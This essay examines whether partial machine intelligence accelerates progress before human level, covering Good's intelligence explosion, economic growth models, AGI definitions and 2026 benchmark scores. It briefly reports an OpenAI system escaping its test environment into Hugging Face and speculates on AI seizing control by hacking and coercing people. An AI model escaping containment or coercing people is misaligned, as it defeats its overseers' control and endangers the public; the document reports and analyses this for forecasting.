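# Can machine intelligence speed up civilisation before it reaches human level? The gradualism objection

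## The question and what would count as acceleration

Machine intelligence is the ability of computer systems to do work that otherwise takes human thought. Economists and AI forecasters disagree about when it begins to speed up civilisation as a whole. Some expect the large change only once machines reach human level, meaning roughly that they can do every cognitive task at least as well as people. Others hold that partial machine intelligence, which does some tasks very well while people still do the rest, already has this effect. The gradualism objection to this second view is that useful tools are nothing new, and the latest ones bring the same gradual progress that societies have had for generations.

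Both sides of the dispute can accept that the tools work. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) cites studies from 2023 in which call-centre workers with an AI assistant became 14% more productive and programmers with a coding assistant finished their tasks 56% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since. Yet a report by Bove (2026) is headlined *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn't more efficient*. Someone watching the programmers sees civilisation speeding up, while someone looking at national output sees it growing as it has for several decades. They disagree partly about the facts and partly about what "speeding up" means.

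### Good's threshold

The idea of a single decisive threshold owes most to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

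Taken literally, the definition sets the bar well above human level, but Good thought the gap was small. He judged it fairly probable that anyone who could build a machine with ordinary human abilities could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. In a passage that Tim Tyler quotes in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that the step from roughly human-level machines to superintelligence might take days rather than years. If so, it hardly matters which of the two levels is used as the threshold.

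Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, allowed that machine intelligence might hit a ceiling before reaching the threshold. People would then have to make do with machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for retrieving information and similar work. He thought even these would almost certainly transform scientific research and trade, and he expected them to translate languages and to write music and poetry at great speed, if without much inspiration. He reserved "explosive" for development far faster than that of any earlier science. If the ceiling existed, he wrote, the main hope of such development would lie in specially bred men and women. So on his account, weaker machines could transform science without causing an explosion.

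He did think those weaker machines would help bring it about. He wrote in 1965 that until someone built an ultraintelligent machine, the best intellectual feats would perhaps come from people and machines in very close partnership, and that by about 1980 such feats would probably attract large grants for further development. The early usefulness of these machines would therefore bring the threshold nearer by attracting funding.

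### Three positions

On the threshold view, the large speed-up begins only when machines reach about human level. Until then, people must do part of every important job, and their pace limits overall progress. Vernor Vinge's essay *The coming technological singularity* is close to this view. It treats superhuman intelligence as essential, without which the world would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

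The early-acceleration claim is that partial machine intelligence raises the rate of progress before machines reach human level. Tyler argues that nobody could design a modern processor without computers, so people and machines together already form an intelligent system that improves itself, and that Good's definition therefore focuses on the wrong event. These premises need testing separately, because a system can improve itself at either a steady or a rising rate.

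The gradualism objection accepts that AI has benefits but denies that they show acceleration. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the economist Charles Jones notes that US growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. In a May 2026 talk, Jones called the scenario in which AI is the next technology on that list "business as usual", though he also thinks a real acceleration is distinctly possible.

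A person can hold more than one of these positions. Someone who expects an explosion at human level can use the gradualism objection to explain why impressive earlier systems do not count. An economist can raise the same objection and expect no explosion at any level. A believer in early acceleration may also expect a further, larger speed-up when machines no longer need people at all. Only the early-acceleration claim and the gradualism objection contradict each other, and only when both concern the same measure over the same years.

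### Two meanings of "gradualism"

Writers use "gradualism" in two conflicting senses. In the gradualism objection, it means that progress stays on its old trend. In the debate about AI takeoff (the transition from modest AI to AI that transforms the world), it means that progress speeds up without a sudden jump.

The takeoff sense owes much to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he contrasts a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration, and judges the latter more likely. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a summary of a 2021 debate between Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, explains that this kind of gradualist expects AI to have already had a major impact on society, and output to have been growing at a wild rate for several years, by the time machines reach human level. Yudkowsky instead expects a phase change at some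 point around human level, in which AI systems would propel themselves from fairly unimpressive to far beyond people, possibly within hours.

A gradualist about takeoff therefore supports the early-acceleration claim, while a gradualist in the economist's sense opposes it. The common name for the continuous path, "slow takeoff", adds to the confusion. "Continuous takeoff" is better because it leaves the speed open. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, which discusses a forecasting model by Tom Davidson, compares the path to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. Davidson predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within a year after that. His forecast has no jump in it, but it is far from the old trend. Similarly, a growth rate that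 rises by one percentage point every year goes from 2% to 12% in a decade without a jump.

### Level gains and growth rates

An economy that grows by 2% a year doubles its output in about 35 years, and one that grows by 3% doubles it in about 23. Even at a steady 2%, an economy adds more output each year. If it starts with an output of 100, it adds 2 in the first year, and once it has doubled it adds 4 a year. People who live through this may well feel that history is speeding up, but the dispute is about the growth rate, which has not changed.

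Suppose a new tool makes everyone 10% richer and takes ten years to spread. Over that decade, the economy grows by about 3% a year instead of 2%. Once everybody has the tool, growth returns to 2%. People remain 10% richer than they would have been without it, which puts them permanently about five years ahead. This is a level gain, whereas acceleration would mean that growth rose to 3% and stayed there.

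| Years from the start | Steady 2% growth | 10% level gain over the first decade | Lasting rise to 3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 122 | 134 | 134 |
| 50 | 269 | 296 | 438 |
| 100 | 724 | 797 | 1,922 |

The level gain and the lasting rise are almost indistinguishable after ten years, but after a century the economy with the lasting rise is more than twice the size of the other. Ten years of unusually fast growth would therefore fit the gradualism objection and the early-acceleration claim equally well, unless there were some other reason to expect the fast growth to last or fade.

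Published forecasts of AI's effect can take the form of a level gain. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, a study for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, multiplies the share of the economy that AI will affect by the fraction of labour costs it will save there. The share starts at just under 10% of current GDP and grows to about 15% over two decades, while the saving rises from about 25% to 40%. The result is a limited gain, which raises growth only while firms are still adopting the tools or the tools are still improving. Arnon projects that the boost to annual growth will peak at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and then fade, leaving GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075 than it would have been. A lasting boost of less than 0.04 points remains, because the industries that use AI most also grow fastest and come to make up more of the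 economy. But Arnon leaves out any effect of AI on innovation, the most plausible source of a lasting acceleration. The return to trend follows largely from that omission, so it is weak evidence against the early-acceleration claim.

Baily and colleagues sort inventions by how long their effect on growth lasts. The light bulb let people see their work and do it more safely, but once every workplace had bulbs, the direct gains ended and growth fell back. The electric dynamo raised growth for longer because it led to other inventions. Factories no longer needed belts to carry power from a central engine, so their owners could lay them out differently, and each such change brought a one-time gain like the light bulb's, overlapping with the last. The compound microscope made research itself more efficient, and they credit such inventions with a sustained rise in productivity growth. They find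 that generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope, but add that economies have historically taken a long time to absorb revolutionary technologies.

Their scheme makes the line between a level gain and acceleration less sharp than the table suggests, because a long enough series of level gains, each arriving before the last has run out, is a higher growth rate. But the 2% trend already contains such a series, which is a difficulty for the early-acceleration claim. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that many of the great inventions since the 1870s also automated part of the work of finding new ideas, through better scientific instruments for example, and that none of them apparently changed the long-run growth rate. To raise that rate, AI would have to do more for research than those inventions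 did, or do it faster.

Acceleration means a lasting rise above the rate that would have held without the cause in question, and nobody can observe that rate. Jones suggests that the great inventions of the past may have kept growth from slowing. If growth would have sunk to 1% without AI and AI holds it at 2%, AI has doubled the growth rate compared with the alternative, but a chart of national income shows the same straight line as before. An advocate of early acceleration could fairly count this as a success, though a smaller one than the word "acceleration" suggests, since civilisation would be moving no faster than it did in 1990. The claim would also become hard to refute, because any chart of steady growth would be compatible with it.

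Very long baselines create the opposite problem. Tyler traces the intelligence explosion back to the evolution of the first brains. Progress has plainly sped up over those hundreds of millions of years, and a gradualist can agree with that. The dispute is about whether today's machines push progress above the pace of the past century, which that longer history doesn't settle.

### What to measure

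Output per person is the usual measure of a civilisation's pace, mainly because the records are long and fairly consistent, but it misses a good deal. Conversable Economist raises the possibility that AI-based medical research will give people now alive several more decades of healthy life, and that such gains will matter more for human well-being than AI's effect on total growth.

Good's own measure was the rate of discovery. His sign of an intelligence explosion was that medicine and other pressing problems would "make giant strides every month", and he did not mention national income. Discovery can speed up years before output does, because people still have to test a drug, build a factory or persuade a hospital to change its routine. Output can also grow quickly with little discovery, as when a poor country adopts methods that richer ones already use. Discoveries are also harder to count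 than dollars, because whoever counts them has to weigh a minor theorem against a new class of medicines.

Another candidate is power to act on the world, meaning what people and their machines can do, whether or not anyone benefits. The answer can depend on how this power is measured. Jones points out that a desktop computer today has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, and that nobody is 100 million times more productive. Narrow measures of power also jump more easily than broad ones. According to *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, the research group AI Impacts searched 38 historical trends for sudden breaks and found ten events that produced large and robust ones. One was the Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris in the First World War. Its shells rose 40 kilometres, six times the previous record for anything made by people,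 but the gun achieved little as a weapon.

Power to do harm may diverge most sharply from output. Producing something valuable usually takes many steps that all have to work, so breaking one step can be enough to ruin the result. Jones infers that the dangers of AI may arrive sooner than its economic benefits. For example, a system with superhuman skill in software engineering could help one malicious person hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Output per person could stay on its 2% trend until the attack.

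## What "human-level" means when machine abilities are uneven

Good's argument for a threshold depends on a single human ability, designing machines. Later writers usually use "human level" to mean something broader, which many of them call artificial general intelligence (AGI), but they disagree about what it includes. Some of their definitions almost settle the dispute before anyone looks at the evidence.

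### Four definitions

The strictest definition requires machines to match people at every task, including physical ones. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists, among other tests, the Wozniak coffee test, in which a robot has to enter an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee. If machines did all the world's science, engineering and management while people still cooked, laid bricks and nursed the sick, life would probably be changing very fast, but machines would still not meet this definition. Most of the change would have come before the threshold, so the early-acceleration claim would be true almost automatically.

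A second definition covers every cognitive task and leaves out manual work. Its versions differ over how many tasks count and which people set the standard. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses "AGI" for a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* describes a DeepMind scale on which such a system is "competent", one at the 90th percentile is "expert", and one that outdoes everybody is "superintelligent". The choice of standard matters a great deal for the pace of progress, because the median adult cannot do physics research. A machine could therefore match the median adult at everything and still be unable to do that research.

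OpenAI's 2018 charter takes a third approach and defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work (吴, 2026, *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*). That could still leave a large share of work that people do better, and that share might hold everything else back. The value of work also changes. In 1800 most people farmed, and machines now outdo people at much of what those farmers did, though few of the machines are autonomous. Once machines do a job cheaply, its price falls and "economically valuable work" comes to mean whatever is still expensive, so the threshold can recede as machines improve.

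The fourth definition covers only research. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, Anthropic defines the milestone by how far AI speeds up science. This is the closest of the four to Good's idea, and a system could meet it without being able to run a shop. Suppose growth took off in a year when machines matched the best researchers but could not yet replace lawyers or managers. Both camps could then claim to have been right. The speed-up would have begun at human level by the research definition, as the threshold view predicts, but before human level by the definition that covers every cognitive task, as the early-acceleration claim predicts.

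Weaker definitions put the threshold in the past. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, recalls a 2023 essay in which Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things they hadn't been directly trained to do. Agüera y Arcas separates generality from skill. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. This definition is coherent, but it makes the threshold view look false, since Jones found US growth still on its 2% trend three years later. A defender of the threshold view would sooner reject the definition than give up the view.

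### Why abilities arrive unevenly

Computers have always been far better than people at some mental tasks and useless at others. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the era of OpenAI's GPT-4, notes that their lead was enormous in multiplication, much smaller in chess, and nonexistent in writing novels or large programs. Programming has changed a great deal since then, but machines still tend to do worst on open-ended tasks.

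Machine abilities are uneven partly because of the hardware. Genewein and colleagues point out that a language model can take in several books in seconds, and that its owner can copy it along with everything it has learned. These advantages help much more with recalling facts or searching through possibilities than with judging a delicate negotiation.

Training makes a model's abilities more uneven. A computer can check a proof or a program, so developers can let a model attempt such problems millions of times and reinforce what works. They can't repeat a year of running a hospital millions of times to see which decisions turn out well. This fits 吴's account of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. According to that account, the model approaches or exceeds human performance where the rules are clear and the answers are checkable, but often fails in long procedures with vague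 goals.

Human abilities are uneven too. Evolution made people good at recognising faces and poor at long division, so their sense of what is easy is a bad guide to what will be easy for machines. If each machine ability improves at its own rate, machines will be far ahead of people at many tasks by the time they catch up on the last one. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start. Progress on any single task can still be abrupt. Second Thoughts argues that a somewhat more capable system finds a shorter plan and carries out each step faster, so a task can go from hopeless to straightforward in one generation of models.

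Chess engines won with abilities quite unlike a human champion's. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov very probably had the better feel for a position, but the machine made up for this by searching millions of positions a second. Go engines had a stranger weakness. Years after the engines had overtaken the best professionals, amateurs learned to beat one of the strongest by slowly closing a loop around a group of its stones, a danger that a moderately good human player would notice. Most people would have guessed that nobody could reach the top without that skill.

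A research system might likewise lack a good scientist's sense of which idea to pursue, and make up for it by pursuing all of them. How well this would work depends on the field, because a chess engine can try out a move almost instantly, while testing a drug takes years.

### Several thresholds under one name

People who ask when AI will reach human level usually want to know something else, such as when it will speed up research, transform the economy or become able to seize control. Each of these requires a different set of abilities, and it is far from obvious that any of them requires every human ability.

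Machines could speed up research while people still have to do part of the work. That part would limit the gain, but the machines might also help build successors that can do all of it. The important date would then be when full automation comes within reach, which could be well before it happens. Reaching human level may also not be enough for a dramatic effect, since a machine that works exactly as well as one researcher, at the same speed and cost, adds only what one more researcher would. Any dramatic effect has to come from the ways machines surpass people, such as being cheap to copy or knowing every field at once.

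Machines that could do 80% of jobs, or all office work but no manual work, would disrupt many lives while falling short of the stricter definitions of "human-level". Seizing control might take an even narrower set of abilities. A system that was bad at poetry could be dangerous if it could break into computers and use them to coerce people. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman discusses an incident in which an OpenAI system got out of its test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was far less serious than taking over a country, but it happened while leading models still made elementary mistakes in counting the objects in a picture.

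The label "human-level" is still useful because everyone roughly understands it, and machines that can do every cognitive task can certainly do research. It misleads when someone cites a missing human ability as proof that nothing important is near, because the feared or hoped-for outcome may not depend on that ability. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularised the term AGI, told Musser, "The human level is an arbitrary point." Genewein and colleagues suggest that a series of transformative changes across science and technology may be a better picture than a single step when AGI arrives. According to 吴, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy expects AGI to blend so smoothly into existing growth that nobody will find a bend in the growth curve, even afterwards.

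### The definitions in late 2026

GPT-6 Astra's results at its release show how uneven a leading model can be. The scores below come from AGI Society.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve very hard mathematical problems | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out the rules of unfamiliar environments | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 72.6% |
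| Agents' Last Exam | Complete complex professional tasks | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | Carry out office procedures | 41.4% |

The two ARC-AGI-3 scores come from the same model, which got the higher one with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. What the machine can do therefore depends on the software around it. The percentages alone are also weak evidence of how the model compares with people, since a person might score below 41% on the office procedures.

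*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) instead uses questions that people find easy. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions, in 136 families of four close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers kept a family only if at least three out of four people solved its original question and a group of AI models had made at least one error on each of its questions. They then gave every question to each of 18 models six times, without tools such as web search.

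On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. To count as consistent, a model had to answer each of the four variants correctly on all four tries, or sixteen times in all. By that measure the five best averaged 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 19%. Part of the drop comes from requiring sixteen correct answers. If errors were random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all sixteen right in about 61% of cases. The leading models did better than that because their errors cluster on particular questions.

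Kelly and colleagues did not show that people are more reliable than models. Individual people, working without calculators or other aids, got 91% of the original questions right on one try, fewer than the best models did. The researchers did not test whether people keep answering correctly over sixteen tries, and they had deliberately chosen questions that made models fail.

The exam gives much better evidence that people and machines fail at different tasks. On the 315 original questions from which the researchers chose the final set, people did best on vision, at 84%, and worst on mathematics and rule-following, at 76%. On the final set, the models scored 83% on vision and 98% on mathematics and rule-following. Visual errors made up 73% of the models' wrong answers, and most of these came from misjudging positions or miscounting objects. Longer reasoning did little to help with vision.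 When the researchers reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its consistency fell by only 3 percentage points on vision, compared with 42 on mathematics and rule-following. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that are also easy for people, exposed consistent weaknesses in the models too.

Such gaps may not last long. GPT-6 Astra scored 83% for consistency and GPT-6.2 Astra scored nine points higher, while Anthropic's Claude Fable rose from 50% to 74% between versions 5.1 and 5.2. Any weakness that remains will matter more in some jobs than in others. Miscounting overlapping objects could ruin a stocktake, but it matters little in mathematics. Kelly and colleagues credit AI with helping to make formally verified progress there on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

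Reliability over long stretches of work is probably a bigger obstacle. Huxiu reports that GPT-6 Astra could work independently for 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. The same article describes an AI that managed a small shop in San Francisco on its own. It fell behind on the rent and granted leave indiscriminately, and the shop lost $62,000 in its first four months.

GPT-6 Astra has no hands, so it falls short of the strictest definition. It comes closer to meeting the economic definition, but Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, finds no public evidence that the model is better than people at most economically valuable work. Even within AI research, abilities are uneven. OpenAI estimates that AI agents working without human help succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models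 for users (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026).

### Whether present systems already count

Some serious writers say that machines have reached human level. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*. They informally count a system as generally intelligent if it can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", a definition quoted by Tree of Woe in *Well, That Happened Fast*. They conclude that if individual people have general intelligence, current language models have it too. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence *is* here* supports a qualified version of this claim, that AI has expert-level but "jagged" competence across many cognitive tasks. He remarks that nobody requires a physicist to have a Nobel Prize to count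 as intelligent.

Heads of AI companies have made similar statements with less argument. After the release of GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said AGI had arrived, and Brockman said he personally thought so too. AGI Society points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, and that this had not happened. His remark fits the economist Robin Hanson's point that machine intelligence has no date of invention.

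In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus argues that Chen and colleagues mistake success at individual, often well-known tasks for intelligence itself, and redefine AGI to reach their conclusion. In his view, the term originally meant robust and flexible competence across a wide range of environments. Todd reports that today's systems rank as "emerging" on the DeepMind scale, one level below "competent", and that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, said in early 2026 that AGI could arrive in five years. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first.

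Chen and colleagues have a good case if machines are compared with one person, since no individual can do everything either. But an economy relies on millions of people with different skills, and a machine as versatile as any one of them could still leave crucial jobs undone. Marcus's objection has a similar limitation. If machines did every cognitive task well by what he calls statistical approximation, people would no longer set the pace of mental work, whether or not the machines had "intelligence itself". Goertzel's complaint may even support the early-acceleration claim. He told Musser that GPT-6 Astra only does faster what he could do on his own, but doing the same research faster is one way to speed up progress.

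### The definition that fits the question

The best definition for deciding when the speed-up begins is that machines reach human level when they can do essentially every cognitive task at least as well as the people who do it for a living. The comparison has to be with those people because the median adult does no research. The tasks can be divided among different systems. "Essentially" allows for a few weaknesses, provided that nobody has to stand by to correct them. "Human-level" has this meaning from here on.

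The chosen definition suits the threshold view's reasoning because it marks the point at which people no longer limit the pace of mental work. The research definition would favour the threshold view from the outset, and the physical one would favour the early-acceleration claim. People will disagree about how reliable a system must be to meet the chosen definition, but the systems of late 2026 are not a borderline case. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that people are still central to AI development. Today's systems are therefore partial machine intelligence, and any acceleration they have already caused began before human level.

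## The case that partial machine intelligence speeds up progress

People plainly find today's partial machine intelligence useful. Getting from that fact to the early-acceleration claim takes an argument with three premises:

1. Machine ability is useful in degrees. A system that does part of a job well is worth having, even if people must do the rest.
2. People put some of that usefulness into making further technology, including better machines.
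3. This raises the rate of progress above the rate that earlier tools were already sustaining.

If all three premises are true, progress accelerates before machines reach human level. Only premise 3 is about a rate, and the argument can look complete without it.

### Self-improvement without a self-improving machine

Good imagined an intelligence explosion in which one machine designs a better one. Tyler replies in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* that any intelligent system able to modify its own algorithm is enough, including people and machines together. His best examples come from programming. When he started, he wrote machine code for a computer with 32K of memory, most of which the screen used up, and he spent much of his time fitting programs into the rest. Later, high-level languages took over that drudgery, and automatic tools for reorganising code made once-hopeless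 projects possible. Machines were doing a large part of what programmers used to do, though they were not yet expert programmers.

Tyler quotes Yudkowsky's remark that people could in principle also produce an intelligence explosion by using brain-computer interfaces to design better ones. Tyler replies that keyboards, mice, eyes and hands have served as such interfaces for decades.

He also expects no sudden speed-up when people finally leave the process, because by then machines will have been writing most of the code for some time, and people will have been reviewing it less and less often as they came to trust it. This was a good forecast of how programming would change, though the change has been faster than "gradually" suggests. Chan, Winter and colleagues report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that the share of approved code at Anthropic written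 by AI systems rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

The engineer Eric Drexler reached a similar view by looking at how research and development works. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes "comprehensive AI services", a collection of systems that each do a limited task and together can do any task, including developing new services. Drexler argues that if advances in AI let people gradually automate and speed up every human task, those advances will do the same for all of AI research, since the parts that people still do are human tasks. No single system has to be able to do everything, because designing chips, writing benchmarks and searching for better network designs are separate jobs.

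Drexler argues that AI systems would speed up AI research before anyone built a self-improving agent. Such an agent would have to be good at AI development, and weaker systems with some of the same skill would exist before it. Developers would use those systems in their ordinary research, since combining everything in one autonomous agent would make the engineering harder and gain them nothing. In 2019 he could already cite programs that searched for better network designs and training methods, although people had to define what the programs searched through.

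A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, from the time of GPT-4, applies the same idea to successive language models. Researchers hand a few simple tasks to the current model, which makes the next model slightly easier to build. They can hand more tasks to the next model, so the one after it arrives even sooner. The evidence at the time was anecdotal. For example, one researcher put off all coding for six hours when ChatGPT went down.

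Drexler's first step assumes that people can automate every task bit by bit, which someone who expects a threshold would deny. He concludes that we should expect AI progress per unit of human effort to rise without obvious limit, but effort can become more productive for decades without increasing the overall pace if the remaining problems get harder.

### Growth as machines take over jobs

Tyler and Drexler describe the process without estimating its size. Hanson estimates it in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* by adding computers to a standard growth model. In his model, people's advantage over computers varies from job to job. As computers get cheaper, they take over jobs one by one, starting where the human advantage is smallest. A computer replaces the people in its own job but makes the work of people in other jobs more valuable. At first the second effect is larger, so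 wages rise with the economy. Once machines do most jobs, wages can fall as fast as computer prices. Computers improve and get cheaper continually, so the model has no single date on which machine intelligence is invented.

In the simplest version of the model, the economy's growth rate *g* is

*g* = (*a* + *αn* + *γp*) / (1 − *β* − *γ*)

Here *a* is the growth rate of general technology, *n* is the growth rate of the human population, and *p* is the rate at which computer prices fall. The weights in production are *α* for human labour, *γ* for computers and *β* for all other capital. When machines take over human work, part of *α* moves to *γ*. This raises growth because computers get cheaper far faster than the population grows. Hanson sets *a* at 1% and *n* at 1.5%, and lets computer prices halve every two years, which makes *p* about 35%. The weights start at 0.25 for labour, 0.02 for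 computers and 0.5 for other capital.

| Share of human work that machines take over | Growth per year | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 16 years |
| A quarter | 10% | 7 years |
| Half | 17.5% | 4 years |
| Four fifths | 31% | 27 months |
| All | 45% | 18 months |

Hanson calculated the doubling times for machines doing none, four fifths and all of human work, and the other rows follow from his formula. The growth rate more than doubles by the time machines have taken over a quarter of human work, long before they reach human level. On one set of assumptions, machines go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in only four years.

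The machines in this version do no research, and technology improves at fixed rates. Growth rises because people can make machine workers as fast as the economy needs them, whereas the human population grows slowly. The model therefore supports early acceleration even without premise 2. But the steady climb in the table depends on plentiful machine work making up for scarce human work. It could not do so if some human tasks were weak links, meaning tasks that production cannot do without. Hanson himself says that computers are "mostly irrelevant to growth" while they do only a few jobs.

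Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with experience of production. If machines take over less than 4% of human work, the economy's doubling time drops from 16 years to 13 months. When technology improves at a fixed rate, the same change only reduces it to 14 years. If machines take over very slightly more, growth never settles to a steady rate. The result is so extreme because Hanson's numbers start the economy at the edge of runaway growth. Computers have very probably taken over more than 4% of human work since he wrote, without any such acceleration, so those numbers must be wrong. Some weaker feedback could still exist. Hanson treated this version as a demonstration and based his conclusions on fixed rates.

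He did mention an extrapolation from past growth that put the start of one- to two-year doublings at around 2025, though he warned that it was highly uncertain. That date has passed, and the doublings have not begun.

### Davidson's forecast of 2023

Tom Davidson's framework combines Hanson's idea that machines take over tasks gradually with Drexler's point that some of those tasks are AI research. He published it through the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2023, when he judged that AI could not yet automate 1% of cognitive tasks. The forecast is now old, but it is still the clearest attempt to estimate how much partial systems would shorten the path to human level.

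Davidson starts from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from using the AI and could adapt their work within a year if they made that a priority. His end point is AI that could readily do all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, which is very close to human level as defined above. He admits that 20% is fairly arbitrary, but a single success such as driverless cars could account for 5%, and at 50% the economy might already be transformed.

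Davidson then estimates the distance between the two points in effective compute, which is the computing used to train a system multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. An algorithm that gets the same result with half the computing doubles effective compute. His best guess is that the end point takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as the starting point, though he finds anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible.

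Better algorithms, cheaper chips and higher spending all help cross that distance. In a simple calculation, people alone raise effective compute about tenfold every two years, so a 10,000-fold increase takes eight years. In a fuller simulation with more obstacles, people alone take 12 years. When Davidson lets the partial systems help with research, the time falls to five years.

| Version of the calculation | Years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks |
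|---|---|
| Simple calculation, people only | 8 |
| Full simulation, people only | 12 |
| Full simulation, AI helps | 5 |
| Median of many simulations with varied inputs | 3 |

Partial machine intelligence accounts for the drop from 12 years to five. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson estimates that automating 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research would make progress about 1.3 times as fast, and automating 40% about 1.8 times as fast. Most of the gain at 20% comes from researchers moving to the remaining 80% of tasks, where they could put 1.25 times as much work into each. Each gain would also bring the next stage of automation sooner.

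The median of three years is lower still, partly because AI research may be easier to automate than other work. In a tenth of the simulations the figure is under ten months, and in another tenth it is over 12 years.

These figures show what follows from premises 1 and 2 if automated tasks speed up research roughly as Davidson assumed, but they are not evidence that this happens. The framework also leaves out shortages of training data and delays in putting systems to work. Davidson expected those delays to matter a great deal outside AI companies. He thought that if people kept AI under control, they might take ten years to go from using it in 20% of economic tasks to 95%, even if its abilities took only three years to develop.

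Since then he and others have replaced the single forecast with a more general condition. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector helps research in others and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In one simulation, automating all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors sends the growth rate towards infinity within six years.

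Other recent work argues that such models represent AI too simply. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that most models measure research in units of efficiency, which blurs the difference between running a system more cheaply and building one that can do new things. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) says that Davidson and his co-authors model a "labour explosion", in which machines become more numerous but not more intelligent. It adds that growth can approach infinity only if the time needed to produce each new generation of AI shrinks towards zero. Chan and colleagues estimate that current training runs can take three months or more. Such delays make the most extreme forecasts less likely, but AI progress could still become several times faster.

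### Growth rose before machines could think

The Industrial Revolution shows that machines can speed up progress without human-level intelligence. Steam engines and spinning machines had no intelligence, yet they helped start lasting growth in the countries that industrialised. Output per person there had barely grown for centuries, and it has since grown by something like 1% to 2% a year.

Growth had been speeding up long before that. Forethought cites work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that the growth rates of population and output had risen substantially over the last million years, roughly in step with the size of the population. If, as his model suggests, more people produce more ideas, and more ideas let the world support more people, then machines that do part of the work of having ideas might also speed up growth, even if they can't do everything a person can.

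This history refutes the claim that machines must reach human level to change the pace of civilisation, but Good's and Bostrom's arguments do not depend on that claim, because they concern a much larger and faster change. Not every important machine raises the growth rate, either. Electric motors and computers came after the steam engine, and US growth stayed at about 2% a year. Anyone who argues that AI will speed up progress before it reaches human level still has to explain why its effect should resemble the steam engine's rather than the computer's.

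Davidson points out that people may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks they did in 1700, when most of them worked on farms. The methods they used came nowhere near automating everything. This is good evidence that machines can be useful to varying degrees. But that automation took some three centuries, and Davidson concedes that if AI took over 20% of today's tasks across many decades, it might feel like "progress as normal". Even very extensive automation can leave the growth rate unchanged if it happens slowly enough.

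### Why the speed-up might wait for a threshold

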